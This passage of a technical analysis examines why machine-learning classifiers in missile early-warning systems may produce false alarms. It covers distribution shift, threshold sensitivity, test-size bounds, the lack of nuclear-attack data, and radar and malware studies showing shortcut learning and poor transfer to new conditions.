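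Limited data cause a second problem. The classifier only approximates *P(y | x)*, and the approximation is likely to be worst for kinds of recording that were rare in training. If three of 100,000 training recordings showed gas flares, getting all three wrong would have lowered the classifier's training accuracy by only 0.003 percentage points. It could still misclassify flares when they become common.

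A change of viewing angle alone can make detection less accurate. Piratla describes a 2016 test by Qiu and Yuille in which a standard image-recognition program's score for detecting a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the angle. Detecting a sofa differs from detecting a missile, and newer programs may do better, but satellites also image the same kind of object from many angles.

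Real changes often combine several kinds of shift, but it is still useful to distinguish them because they affect the data differently. A covariate shift is visible in the recordings themselves, even before anyone knows the correct labels. A pure concept shift is the hardest of the three to spot in service, because the correct labels change while the recordings look the same as before.

### How a small shift multiplies false positives

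A strict threshold keeps false positives rare, but it makes their number very sensitive to small changes in the scores. The following example is illustrative because no armed force publishes the scores its classifiers give to harmless events.

Many classifiers compute a raw score of any size and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 at the end. Suppose the raw scores of harmless events follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. If engineers set the threshold 4 standard deviations above the mean, only about 0.003% of harmless events will score above it, and this share is the false positive rate.

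Suppose something, such as a new detector that reads a little high, makes every harmless event look slightly more like a missile. The mean score rises by 1 standard deviation and nobody adjusts the threshold, which is now only 3 standard deviations above the mean. The false positive rate rises to about 0.135%, some 43 times the earlier rate. On 6,500 harmless events a month, false positives increase from 0.2 a month, or one every five months, to nearly nine a month, or about two a week. If the classifier also detects all of about five real events a month, its precision falls from 96% to 38%.

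The increase is so large because the edge of a bell curve, its "tail", thins out very quickly. The share of a normal distribution that lies more than *z* standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−*z*²/2) / (*z*√(2π)), where π is now the usual 3.14. Dividing the value for *z* = 3 by the value for *z* = 4 gives (4/3) × e^3.5, or about 44, which is close to the exact answer. The same formula shows that stricter thresholds suffer larger relative increases:

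| Threshold, in standard deviations above the original mean | Original false positive rate | Rate after the mean rises by 1 standard deviation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 times |
| 3 | 0.135% | 2.3% | 17 times |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.135% | 43 times |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 times |

A strict threshold still produces fewer false positives than a looser one, both before and after the shift, but after the shift it produces more than the engineers promised. An ordinary accuracy check might not reveal the problem, because the share of harmless events that the classifier labels correctly only falls from 99.997% to 99.865%.

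Even if the shift affects only a tenth of the events, perhaps those from one new satellite, the overall false positive rate still rises about fivefold. The rate can also rise when the mean stays the same. If the standard deviation of the scores grows by a third, the old threshold is again only 3 standard deviations from the mean, and the rate again becomes 0.135%.

The factor of 43 depends on the scores following a bell curve. An exponential distribution has a much thicker tail. With the threshold again 4 standard deviations above the mean, the false positive rate would start at about 0.7%, and the same shift would raise it to 1.8%. That is less than a threefold increase, but it adds many more false positives than the same shift does under the bell curve. Engineers can check the shape of the curve near the mean, where they have thousands of scores. They may have only a handful near the threshold,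 so they know least about the part of the curve that determines the false positive rate.

Raising the threshold by 1 standard deviation would restore the original false positive rate. The classifier would still detect as many launches as before if the new detector has raised their scores by the same amount, but it would miss more if only the scores of harmless events have risen. Someone has to notice the shift before making this correction, which is a separate monitoring problem.

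States may also disagree about where the threshold should be. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, says that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, because they fear a surprise strike on their nuclear forces. American officials have the opposite priority. In the example above, a state that set its threshold at 3 standard deviations to miss fewer launches would have about nine false positives a month before the shift and nearly 150 after it.

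### How much testing a low error rate requires

Engineers might try to show that the classifier's false positive rate is at most 0.003% by running it on many harmless events and finding no errors. By the rule of three, they would need about 100,000 events to show this with 95% confidence.

1. Let *p* be the true false positive rate. The chance that the classifier handles one harmless event correctly is 1 − *p*.
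2. If the events are independent of one another, the chance that it handles all *n* of them correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
3. The engineers want to rule out any value of *p* that would make such a perfect result very unlikely, say with a chance below 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

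After *n* trials without an error, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. To show that it is at most 0.003% (0.00317% before rounding), they need roughly 95,000 trials. At 6,500 events a month, that means nearly 15 months without a false positive. If one occurs, they need about 150,000 events in total for the same confidence.

The rule also applies to the filter for false tracks, which discarded no real events in its study. Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the sample of more than 100,000. If the sample had the usual ratio of 1 to 1,200, it contained only about 83, and the rule gives 3/83, or 3.6%. A filter that loses one real missile in 28 would then have had about a 5% chance of discarding none in the study. The developers may well have included more real tracks, which would make the evidence stronger.

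Both conditions in the derivation can fail. Events are often not independent, because one bright cloud or long-lasting fire can produce many similar tracks. If the 95,000 tracks came in groups of ten near-copies, they would count as only about 9,500 independent trials, and the bound would be ten times weaker. Related false positives also tend to arrive together, as the five reported launches did in 1983, and a group of them could look more like an attack than a single error would.

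More seriously, the bound applies only to events from the same distribution as the test events. Suppose the classifier in the example made no errors on its 95,000 test events, and the mean score then rose by 1 standard deviation. Its real false positive rate would be 43 times the bound, even though the test was done correctly.

A more cautious bound allows for harmless events from conditions that the test did not cover. If these make up a share *ε* of the harmless events in service, the classifier might get every one of them wrong, so engineers can guarantee only that the error rate is at most about 3/*n* + *ε*. If one harmless event in 1,000 is of a new kind, they can guarantee no better than 0.1%, however large the test was. This is a worst case, and a good classifier will usually handle many unfamiliar events correctly. But to guarantee 0.003% without assuming so, the engineers would have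 to know that fewer than one harmless event in 30,000 will be of a new kind, and it is hard to see how they could know that in advance.

### The missing record of a nuclear attack

Many critics of AI in nuclear warning rely on the simpler point that nobody has data on a nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues make this argument carefully, about decision-support tools that would predict a pre-emptive nuclear strike (one by a state that expects to be attacked itself) before any missile is launched. They write that there is "zero actual data" on what the reliable signs of such a strike would be.

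Their argument applies to any type of software. Intelligence services can track large movements of forces, but movements do not reveal what leaders are thinking, and the leaders may not yet have decided. A state preparing to strike first may look much like one that expects a strike and is preparing to retaliate. Experts who write rules by hand do not know what signs to look for either. A learned model could at best report that something was unusual.

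The Soviet Union tried to build a tool of this kind. VRYAN, a computer program developed by the KGB, the Soviet security service, was meant to compare Soviet and American strength and indicate when a pre-emptive strike had become necessary. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States wanted the ability to strike first. The program's assessments then reinforced that belief, and there was no obvious way to correct them without a real attack for comparison. A classifier trained on the same reports would have had the same problem, although VRYAN itself was not a learned classifier.

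Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, applies the argument more widely, writing that the lack of data from nuclear conflict could make AI fail in early warning and detection. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) reports that Scharre also used the argument in a January 2025 debate on whether AI should have even a limited role in the US nuclear command system. He asked what training data there could be for nuclear war, and added that self-driving cars still cause fatal accidents despite abundant data.

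Nuclear attacks are rare, but warning satellites look for missile launches, and they have recorded many. A missile's engine burns in the same way whether or not its warhead is nuclear. According to Aviation Week's *Spacecom*, the US military has tracked more than 11,000 missile launches since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Futurism's *Tracking Missiles* quotes a Lockheed Martin executive who puts the worldwide total at over 1,000 ballistic missile launches a year, though his company builds the satellites and has an interest in a high number. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that SBIRS also records thousands of events a year that are unrelated to missiles, and that an Air Force intelligence centre keeps a catalogue of the infrared signatures of missiles and aircraft.

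The reply works well against the wider version of the argument. A classifier that only has to decide whether a bright spot is a missile launch can learn from real launches, including test flights of the intercontinental missiles that would carry nuclear warheads. Much of the disagreement in the 2025 debate comes from the difference between that task and judging whether a nuclear attack is under way, which was the judgement Scharre was most worried about. His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, wanted AI for tasks such as recognising patterns and working out flight paths, to give a president more time in the half-hour or less before an intercontinental missile lands. Recorded launches are relevant to those tasks but are little help in judging whether an attack is under way.

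Even for launch detection, the recorded data have gaps. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that data exist on ballistic missile launches but expect developers to need synthetic data for newer or less tested missiles. A large nuclear attack could involve hundreds of launches within minutes, from silos and submarines, while the attacker jams or blinds the sensors. Each missile's flame might resemble recorded ones, but nobody has recorded so many launches under those conditions.

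Engineers can measure the false positive rate for ordinary conditions without any attack data, because warning systems record thousands of harmless events every month. They do need attack data to measure how many real attacks the classifier would miss.

The lack of attack data can still cause false positives indirectly. If developers train on simulated attacks instead, a harmless event that resembles one could get a high score, as the 1979 exercise data probably would have. Hruby and Miller mention that there are also few data on failures of the warning systems themselves. A classifier will therefore have had little chance to learn what data from a faulty sensor look like.

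### Peacetime data and crisis data

Engineers lack examples of the harmless events that occur in a crisis. During a confrontation between nuclear powers, armed forces might disperse bombers, send submarines to sea, jam radars and test missiles as a signal of resolve. None of this is an attack, but a classifier trained on peacetime data would have had few examples of it. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the key challenges in using AI safely for nuclear decisions. She adds that data from other kinds of crisis may not help, because each nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved.

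All three kinds of shift could happen at once. Missile tests and conventional strikes would change the base rate of launches. Jamming and smoke would alter the recordings. The same bomber movement that meant a routine exercise last month might now mean preparation for war.

Some crisis data exist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* reports that the system's satellites warned US and Israeli forces of Iran's missile strikes in April and October 2024, which it calls the largest missile attacks in history. Recordings of those attacks would be very useful for training a theatre-warning classifier, but less useful for strategic warning, because the missiles were conventional and no nuclear power was preparing its nuclear forces against another.

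Even a complete recording of a nuclear crisis would prove little about a classifier's false positive rate. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. At 6,500 candidate events a month, a crisis of that length would produce about 2,800. If a classifier classified every one correctly, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on its false positive rate, more than 30 times higher than the bound from 15 months of peacetime. That bound would apply only to crises like the one recorded.

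A long peacetime record could make the problem worse. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a system that performs adequately in peacetime may give leaders a false sense of security, even though they have almost no evidence of how it would perform in a crisis. Scharre repeated the point in 2025, according to Breaking Defense. He also claimed that people can respond flexibly to new conditions and AI cannot. That is too simple, because human analysts have never seen a nuclear war either, though they can at least draw on information that the classifier never receives.

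A crisis also changes how much a crew should trust a threat label. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a label is correct equal the prior odds of a real attack multiplied by *d*/*f*. Suppose a crisis makes an attack ten times more likely, while unfamiliar activity raises the false positive rate 43 times, as in the earlier example. If the detection rate stays the same, the odds that the label is correct fall to less than a quarter of their peacetime value. A crew would know about the crisis but probably not about the higher false positive rate, so it would tend to trust the label more even though the label was less likely to be correct.

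## Laboratory experiments with radar and infrared classifiers

The theory shows how a shortcut could raise the false positive rate, but not whether trained classifiers rely on shortcuts. Some of the clearest tests use radar images of parked vehicles, because a public set of these images has existed since the 1990s. In several of these tests, a classifier could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

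### How training rewards a shortcut

A training program has no way of knowing which parts of a recording come from the object. In one of the simplest kinds of classifier, each feature of the recording has one internal number, called its weight, and after every example the program changes that weight as follows:

change in weight = learning rate × (label − score) × value of the feature

The label is 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless event, and the learning rate is a small constant. Suppose there are two features (the numbers are invented). One describes the object and is +1 for every threat and −1 for every harmless event. The other describes the background and is +2 at the place where all the threats were recorded and −2 where all the harmless events were. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the background feature is twice as large in magnitude, so its weight grows twice as fast.

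Once the scores are close to the labels, (label − score) is almost zero and learning nearly stops. If the weights have reached 1 and 2 by then, a threat from the training data has a raw score of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−raw score)) converts this to 0.993.

Suppose a harmless event occurs against the background where the threats were recorded. Its raw score is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3, which converts to 0.95. The object feature correctly lowers the score, but the background feature raises it by more. Training did not correct the weights because the two features always indicated the same class in the training data.

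A shared viewing angle or a detector that reads slightly high would have the same effect as the shared background. Large neural networks learn their own features and are much harder to analyse, but their training likewise rewards any feature that predicts the label.

In a popular story about this mistake, retold by Piratla, a team trained a model to distinguish photographs of tanks in a forest from photographs of the forest alone. The model did well on photographs held back for testing but no better than chance in the field. All the tank photographs came from a cloudy day and the others from clear days, so the model had learned to recognise the weather. Piratla calls this an anecdote, cites only a blog post for it, and gives no team, date or dataset that anyone could check, so the story is a good illustration but not evidence.

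### Recognising a vehicle from the ground around it

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses a moving antenna, usually on an aircraft or satellite, to build an image of the ground, even at night or through cloud. A vehicle appears as a group of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. MSTAR, the best-known public set of such images, shows ten types of military vehicle. Researchers normally train classifiers on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test them on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees.

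Modern networks correctly identify about 99% of MSTAR test images. However, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that the training and test images show the same vehicles in the same places. A network could therefore get the right answer by recognising the ground instead of the vehicle.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this by blanking out a square in the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 99.1% for whole images and 10% for guessing. A smaller blank square, which left much more ground visible, gave almost the same result (74.9%), so the information that identifies the vehicle is not confined to the ground right next to it.

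Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well by using the shared background, and that they warned against applying MSTAR results to real conditions. In 2018, a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on background alone reached over 40% accuracy.

Such experiments prove that the background contains enough information to identify many of the vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information. Belloni and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2021 by training a network on whole images, then removing the background or the vehicle from the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the background and to 27% without the vehicle. Part of each drop may be due to the blank areas, which the network had never seen in training.

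Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much the vehicle, its shadow and the background each contributed to a network's score for the correct vehicle type. A part's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every possible combination of the other parts. Across eight networks, the background supplied between 27% and 50% of the total contribution, and in four of them it contributed more than the vehicle did. The network that relied most on the background also had the highest test accuracy.

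Li and colleagues also looked for the cause of this reliance on the background. The ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differed between vehicle types, and these differences were similar in the training and test images. When the researchers evened out the ratios, the networks relied less on the background, but the larger ones still used its texture. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect how it reflects radar.

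### Changing the ground

In *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained six networks on ordinary MSTAR images, where accuracy was between 96% and 98%. They then cut each test vehicle and its shadow out of the image and placed them on other ground recorded by the same sensor. Accuracy fell by 48 to 73 percentage points, depending on the network.

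Even brightening the original ground by 3 decibels, which doubles the reflected power, lowered the networks' scores by 35 to 73 points. A miscalibrated radar would not have quite this effect, because it would brighten the vehicle as well.

Peng and colleagues then retrained the networks with extra copies of each image that had blank or random backgrounds, penalising a network whenever its internal features differed between the original and the copy. After this retraining, new ground lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Brighter ground still lowered the accuracy of the three general-purpose networks by 17 to 22 points, but that of the three designed for radar by less than 5.

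Cutting and pasting vehicles onto new backgrounds may exaggerate both the drop in performance and the improvement from retraining. A pasted vehicle has an artificial outline, and its image still includes reflections from the old ground. Only the retrained networks had been trained on images with similar outlines.

A real change of scene avoids this problem. ATRNet-STAR, a newer public set, shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya used it in two ways. In the random split, training and test images came from the same scenes. In the scene change, a network trained on sandstone and bare soil had to identify vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland. The table compares the results with those for MSTAR:

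| Part of the image shown | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Collecting images in several scenes did not stop the network from using the background as a shortcut. When the images were split randomly into training and test sets, the network still identified 63.3% of the vehicles from the background alone. The random split probably makes this easier, because images taken from neighbouring directions are nearly identical and can end up in both sets. In new scenes, relying on the background caused errors, and hiding it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

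Those 8 points are a small part of the loss. The network scored 96.8% on held-back images from the scenes it had trained on, and its accuracy fell 74 points when the scene changed. The 8-point share may be small because the "vehicle only" images still contained a lot of ground. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and the box around a typical vehicle was 45 by 45 pixels, so more than two-thirds of the square lay outside the box. The ground also changes how the vehicle itself looks, because radar signals bounce between the two. The experiment shows that the shortcut does harm, but it doesn't explain most of the drop.

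Shaya tested SARATR-X, which its developers had pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, and found that it relied on the background more than the original network did. It identified 79.2% of the MSTAR vehicles from background alone, about 6 points more, although the two networks scored the same on whole images. Its accuracy in new scenes was only 16.8%. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X may have learned a lot about terrain during pre-training but did not test this, and a different training procedure might change the result.

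### When the viewing angle becomes a clue

Classifiers can also use the sensor's viewing angle as a shortcut. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some downward angles and tested them on images from others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images at the angle closest to the test angle.

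A further experiment separated the effect of the shortcut from that of vehicles looking different at different angles, which could by itself explain these losses. Thirty vehicle types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, while the other ten had them only at 15. The test was at 60 degrees. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees. It assigned 89.5% of the ten types' images to one of the thirty types it had seen at 60 degrees, more than the 75% expected if its answers had been spread evenly over all forty.

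Shaya's explanation is that the network treated the look of the 60-degree view as a sign that the vehicle was one of the thirty. It did quite well on those thirty, with 68.6% accuracy, so a user could easily have thought it worked at this angle.

The same could happen in a warning system trained on uneven records. Suppose developers had recordings of missile launches from both an old and a new satellite, but recordings of gas flares only from the old one. A classifier could learn to treat any signal with the new satellite's characteristics as a launch, and so mislabel a flare recorded by that satellite as a threat. Nobody has published such a test on warning data, but the radar result is some evidence that it could happen.

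### Training on simulated images

The SAMPLE dataset, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, pairs real radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated images of the same vehicles in the same positions. Researchers can use it to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when it trains on simulated images.

According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, its developers carefully matched the digital vehicles to the real ones, using photographs to position doors and hatches, because even small parts affect the image at a radar wavelength of about 3 centimetres. The simulated ground, however, was flat and evenly rough, without the rocks and plants of a real field. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that this makes the ground's speckle and brightness visibly different from those in real images.

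A standard network trained only on the simulated images identified about 64% of the real ones. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, raised this to over 95% by adding random noise to the training images, randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout), softening the labels to reduce overconfidence, and averaging the outputs of several networks.

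The background also contributes to this gap. *IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a network that scored 99.9% on simulated SAMPLE images, 93.8% on real ones and 87.7% when the real vehicles stood on unfamiliar ground. Using software to isolate the vehicle and its shadow from the background lowered accuracy on the real images to 70.1%. The software drew the outlines well on simulated images but could lose parts of the vehicle on real ones. Removing the background therefore helps only if the removal method also works on the new data.

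The high scores on SAMPLE depend on how closely the simulations match the real vehicles. In 2022, Camus and colleagues tested a more realistic case, using vehicle models taken from the internet. Their bulldozer model was 25 centimetres too wide and had its blade in the wrong position, and a wooden log on another vehicle model had the radar properties of metal. The methods that had worked on SAMPLE failed almost completely, and the best combination's score for a single network fell from 91% to 20%. Training had appeared to go well each time, so a developer who had only simulated data would not have noticed the failure.

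Part of the problem was that SAMPLE's developers had shifted each real image to put the vehicle in the same position as in the matching simulated image, which requires knowing the vehicle's type in advance. Shifting the training images at random made the networks less sensitive to position and raised the best result to 54%. Camus and colleagues then raised accuracy to 75% by varying the simulated surroundings and sensor noise and training the network on images with small changes chosen to make them hard to classify.

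Later work by overlapping teams improved on this. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) used two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways, so that their errors might partly cancel out. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) used only one but varied the ground.

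| Simulated vehicles | Training method | Real images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matched (SAMPLE) | Standard | 64% |
| Closely matched (SAMPLE) | Noise, dropout and softened labels | 91% |
| Generic | Standard | 24% |
| Generic | Noise, dropout and softened labels | 20% |
| Generic | Varied surroundings and difficult changes, 2022 | 75% |
| Generic | Two simulators, 2025 | Almost 88% |
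| Generic | Nine ground surfaces, 2026 | 87% |

The SAMPLE test covers only a limited range of viewing directions, while the tests with generic vehicles use MSTAR images taken from all directions. Part of the difference is therefore because the generic-vehicle tests are harder.

The 2026 study also tested which simplifications matter. Leaving out the reflections between vehicle and ground gave 78%. Including them over perfectly flat ground gave 79%, and rough surfaces gave 82% to 86%, depending on the roughness. A developer without real images would not know which surface to choose, but training a single network on all nine at once avoided the choice and gave 86.5%, as good as the best individual surface.

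These improvements are impressive, but most of the researchers work for Scalian, which develops both simulators, so an independent replication would be valuable. The remaining gap to the 99% from training on real images is also hard to interpret, because those training images showed the same vehicles and ground as the test images.

Developers have no recording of a large nuclear attack to match, so a simulation of one would be closer to the generic-vehicle case than to SAMPLE. The MSTAR researchers found the gap only because they had thousands of real images to test against.

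### Confused vehicle types and false positives

Almost all of these accuracy figures measure confusion between vehicle types. Every complete MSTAR image contains one of ten vehicles, and the network has to choose among them. Classifying a tank as an armoured personnel carrier is a mistake but not a false positive, because both are threats. This kind of error resembles the "event mistyping" in the US warning instruction SI 534-16.

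Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the false positive rate. MSTAR includes eight types of armoured vehicle, a bulldozer and a truck. Suppose that the armoured vehicles count as threats, the bulldozer and truck count as harmless, and each type has the same number of images. A network with 90% accuracy misclassifies 10% of all images. If it never mistakes a bulldozer or truck for an armoured vehicle, its false positive rate is 0%. If all its errors are of that kind, the rate is 50%, because the bulldozer and truck make up only 20% of the set.

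The loss of 50 points in type accuracy in the background experiments shows that the classifier is unreliable in new surroundings, but not whether false positives or missed threats would increase. A classifier that relies on the ground will produce false positives if the new ground resembles the places where threats were recorded, and will miss threats if it resembles the places where harmless objects were recorded.

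Inkawhich and colleagues came closer to measuring false positives when they showed their networks real images of vehicle types that were not in the training data. The improved networks were nearly 10% better than baseline methods at recognising these vehicles as unfamiliar. A classifier that can reject an unfamiliar object is less likely to mistake it for a known threat. However, the test used only vehicles, so it left out most of the harmless things that a warning sensor picks up.

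### False-alarm sources for infrared satellites

A vehicle in a radar image covers dozens of pixels, which show some of its structure, while a missile's flame may cover only a few pixels in an infrared image from a distant warning satellite. The background fills most of the infrared image, so a classifier could be more likely to use it as a shortcut. But a satellite can also track the flame's brightness and movement over time, which a single radar image cannot show.

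Chinese military researchers have studied what causes false alarms in infrared early-warning satellites. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe two papers by Li Wenjie and colleagues at the Air Force Early Warning Academy. The 2019 paper analysed the radiation from false-alarm sources in space to support the development of technology that could identify them. The 2020 paper reviewed the causes of false alarms in infrared satellites and proposed technical ways to suppress them. Richter and Tom present both papers as work on sources and remedies, not as tests of whether a trained classifier still works against a new background.

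Knowing the sources of false alarms helps developers decide which clues a classifier should use. Sunlit cloud reflects a broad range of wavelengths, while hot exhaust gas emits most strongly in particular bands, so a sensor that measures several bands is more likely to tell them apart. A bright star or planet near the edge of the Earth follows a predictable path, and software can compare it with a catalogue. A forest fire usually lasts much longer than a missile's burn and spreads slowly along the ground.

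Each of these clues depends on the instrument, because a new satellite might measure different bands or revisit the same spot at a different interval.

An infrared version of the background test would be simple to design. Developers could remove the flame from recorded launches and, in the same way, the bright spot from recorded fires and clouds, then train a classifier on what remained. If it could still tell the launches from the harmless events, the recordings would contain a shortcut. Unlike in the test with ten vehicle types, developers could also follow up by measuring false positives directly. They would train a classifier on the complete recordings and test it on harmless events against new backgrounds.

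Another approach is to wait for more data before deciding. Richter and Tom mention a 2021 method by three Chinese researchers that combines several scans around the place where a track should appear next. This works well against random noise. If noise has a 1% chance of producing a bright spot there in any one scan, and the scans are independent, it has a one in 100 million chance of doing so in four consecutive scans. But a patch of sunlit cloud that stays bright for several minutes could produce a bright spot in all four.

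## Tests on records from other times and places

In most of the laboratory experiments, researchers chose the change themselves, for example by pasting a vehicle onto new ground. With archived recordings, they can instead train a classifier on one period, network or region and test it on a later or distant one, so the difference between the two sets of data is real. No such test on missile-warning data is public, but researchers have published many in computer security and nuclear-explosion monitoring, two other fields that search for rare hostile events.

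### Two ways to split the data

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling all their records and holding back perhaps a fifth of them. This random split draws the test records from the same days, places and instruments as the training records. Researchers can instead sort the records by date or place, train on one part and test on another. If a classifier scores 99% on the random split and 80% on the sorted one, the new period or place has lowered its score by 19 percentage points.

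A random split can also overstate a classifier's performance by putting near-copies in both the training and test sets, as it probably did with the radar images. One attack on a computer network may produce thousands of almost identical connections, and dozens of stations may record the same earthquake.

Some of the 19-point loss may come from the new place's data being harder to classify, rather than from distribution shift. Researchers can check this by training a second classifier on data from the new place. If it scores only 85% there, harder data accounts for 14 of the 19 points, and moving the first classifier accounts for the other 5.

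Researchers don't control what changes in these tests. The radar experiments could vary the ground while keeping the vehicle the same, but a new region usually has different ground, instruments and kinds of event all at once. The tests are therefore more useful for measuring how much accuracy a detector loses in a real move than for explaining the loss.

### How quickly security data go out of date

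Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied distribution shift for the US Air Force at RAND, a research organisation. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, they reported finding it in the datasets for two tasks, detecting intrusions into computer networks and identifying malware (malicious software). The shift was easier to detect in some datasets than in others.

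One recommendation is to cut a dataset into segments and estimate how much performance a classifier loses over time, called the data decay rate. In the simplest version, engineers train on the first month and test on each later month in turn. In a hypothetical case where the false positive rate starts at 0.1%, rises by 0.05 percentage points a month and must stay below 0.3%, the classifier would need complete retraining after four months. The estimate assumes that the future will change at about the same pace as the past, but a replacement satellite could push the false positive rate to its limit in a day.

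Steier and colleagues also recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares old and new values of one feature, such as brightness. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of recordings with a value of *x* or less. The test finds the largest gap between the two periods:

*D* = max |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|

If 60% of the old recordings but only 45% of the new ones fall below a certain brightness, and no other brightness gives a wider gap, *D* is 0.15. The test needs no labels, so it takes little work to run, but it can miss changes that matter. A change affecting one harmless event in 1,000 can move *D* by at most 0.001, which is far too little to detect in a month's 6,500 events. Such a change could still greatly increase a very low false positive rate.

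The study's main finding about training data is that their age matters as well as their quality. If only recent data are useful, developers have less to train on, which limits how good the classifier can be. This would be a serious problem for missile warning, because discarding every recording more than two years old might remove the only recorded launches of a missile that its owner seldom tests. Later recordings could replace most of the forest fires lost in the same way.

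Researchers in computer security had known for some years that tests which ignored time gave inflated results. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, began with classifiers for Android malware, whose published F1 scores reached 0.99. F1 combines precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Pendlebury and colleagues argued that two experimental mistakes commonly inflated classifiers' scores, on which 1 is perfect. The first, temporal bias, comes from splitting the data into training and test sets in an order that could not occur in real use. For instance, a random split can train a classifier on malware from 2016 and test it on malware from 2014. The second, spatial bias, comes from an unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless programs. The researchers proposed rules for avoiding both and used them to re-examine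 three published classifiers on 129,000 apps collected over three years.

Classifiers can be retrained as their data ages. The original study also evaluated active learning, a form of retraining in which people label only the new cases that would help the classifier most. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of that study, found that classifiers may not remain consistent over time even with retraining.

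These mistakes also occurred outside malware research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a survey by Arp and colleagues, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences over the previous ten years and found that errors of design and evaluation were widespread. Its experiments showed how individual errors can produce unrealistic results. These papers had passed conference review, so a high score from a supplier's private test deserves at least as much suspicion as their results do.

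Where recordings come from can matter as much as when they were made. Researchers often record malware behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated computer where suspicious programs can run safely. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) estimates that detectors' expected performance on users' real computers is about 20% in one scenario and 50% in another. The causes it lists include distribution shift, wrong labels and spurious features, also called shortcuts. Several techniques improved performance by 5% to 30% in relative terms, but even a 30% gain would raise 20% only to 26%. According to the paper, the most promising direction is to train on data from real computers. Missile-warning developers can likewise train on real recordings of harmless events, but not of a nuclear attack.

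### Moving a detector to another network

Recent intrusion detectors do very well on random splits, where the training and test records come from the same data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four of them on "flows", each a summary of one connection between computers. It set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% on one batch of harmless flows. The rates on a second batch from the same data were between 0.97% and 1.04%, and the detectors caught at least 99.9% of known attacks. The paper calls these results a ceiling on performance in the field, not an estimate of it.

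The threshold carried over accurately because the random split made the two batches alike. The F1 scores of about 0.986 also depend on the mix of traffic. Given those scores, about a quarter of the test flows must have been attacks, which is the kind of unrealistic mix that Erbacher criticised.

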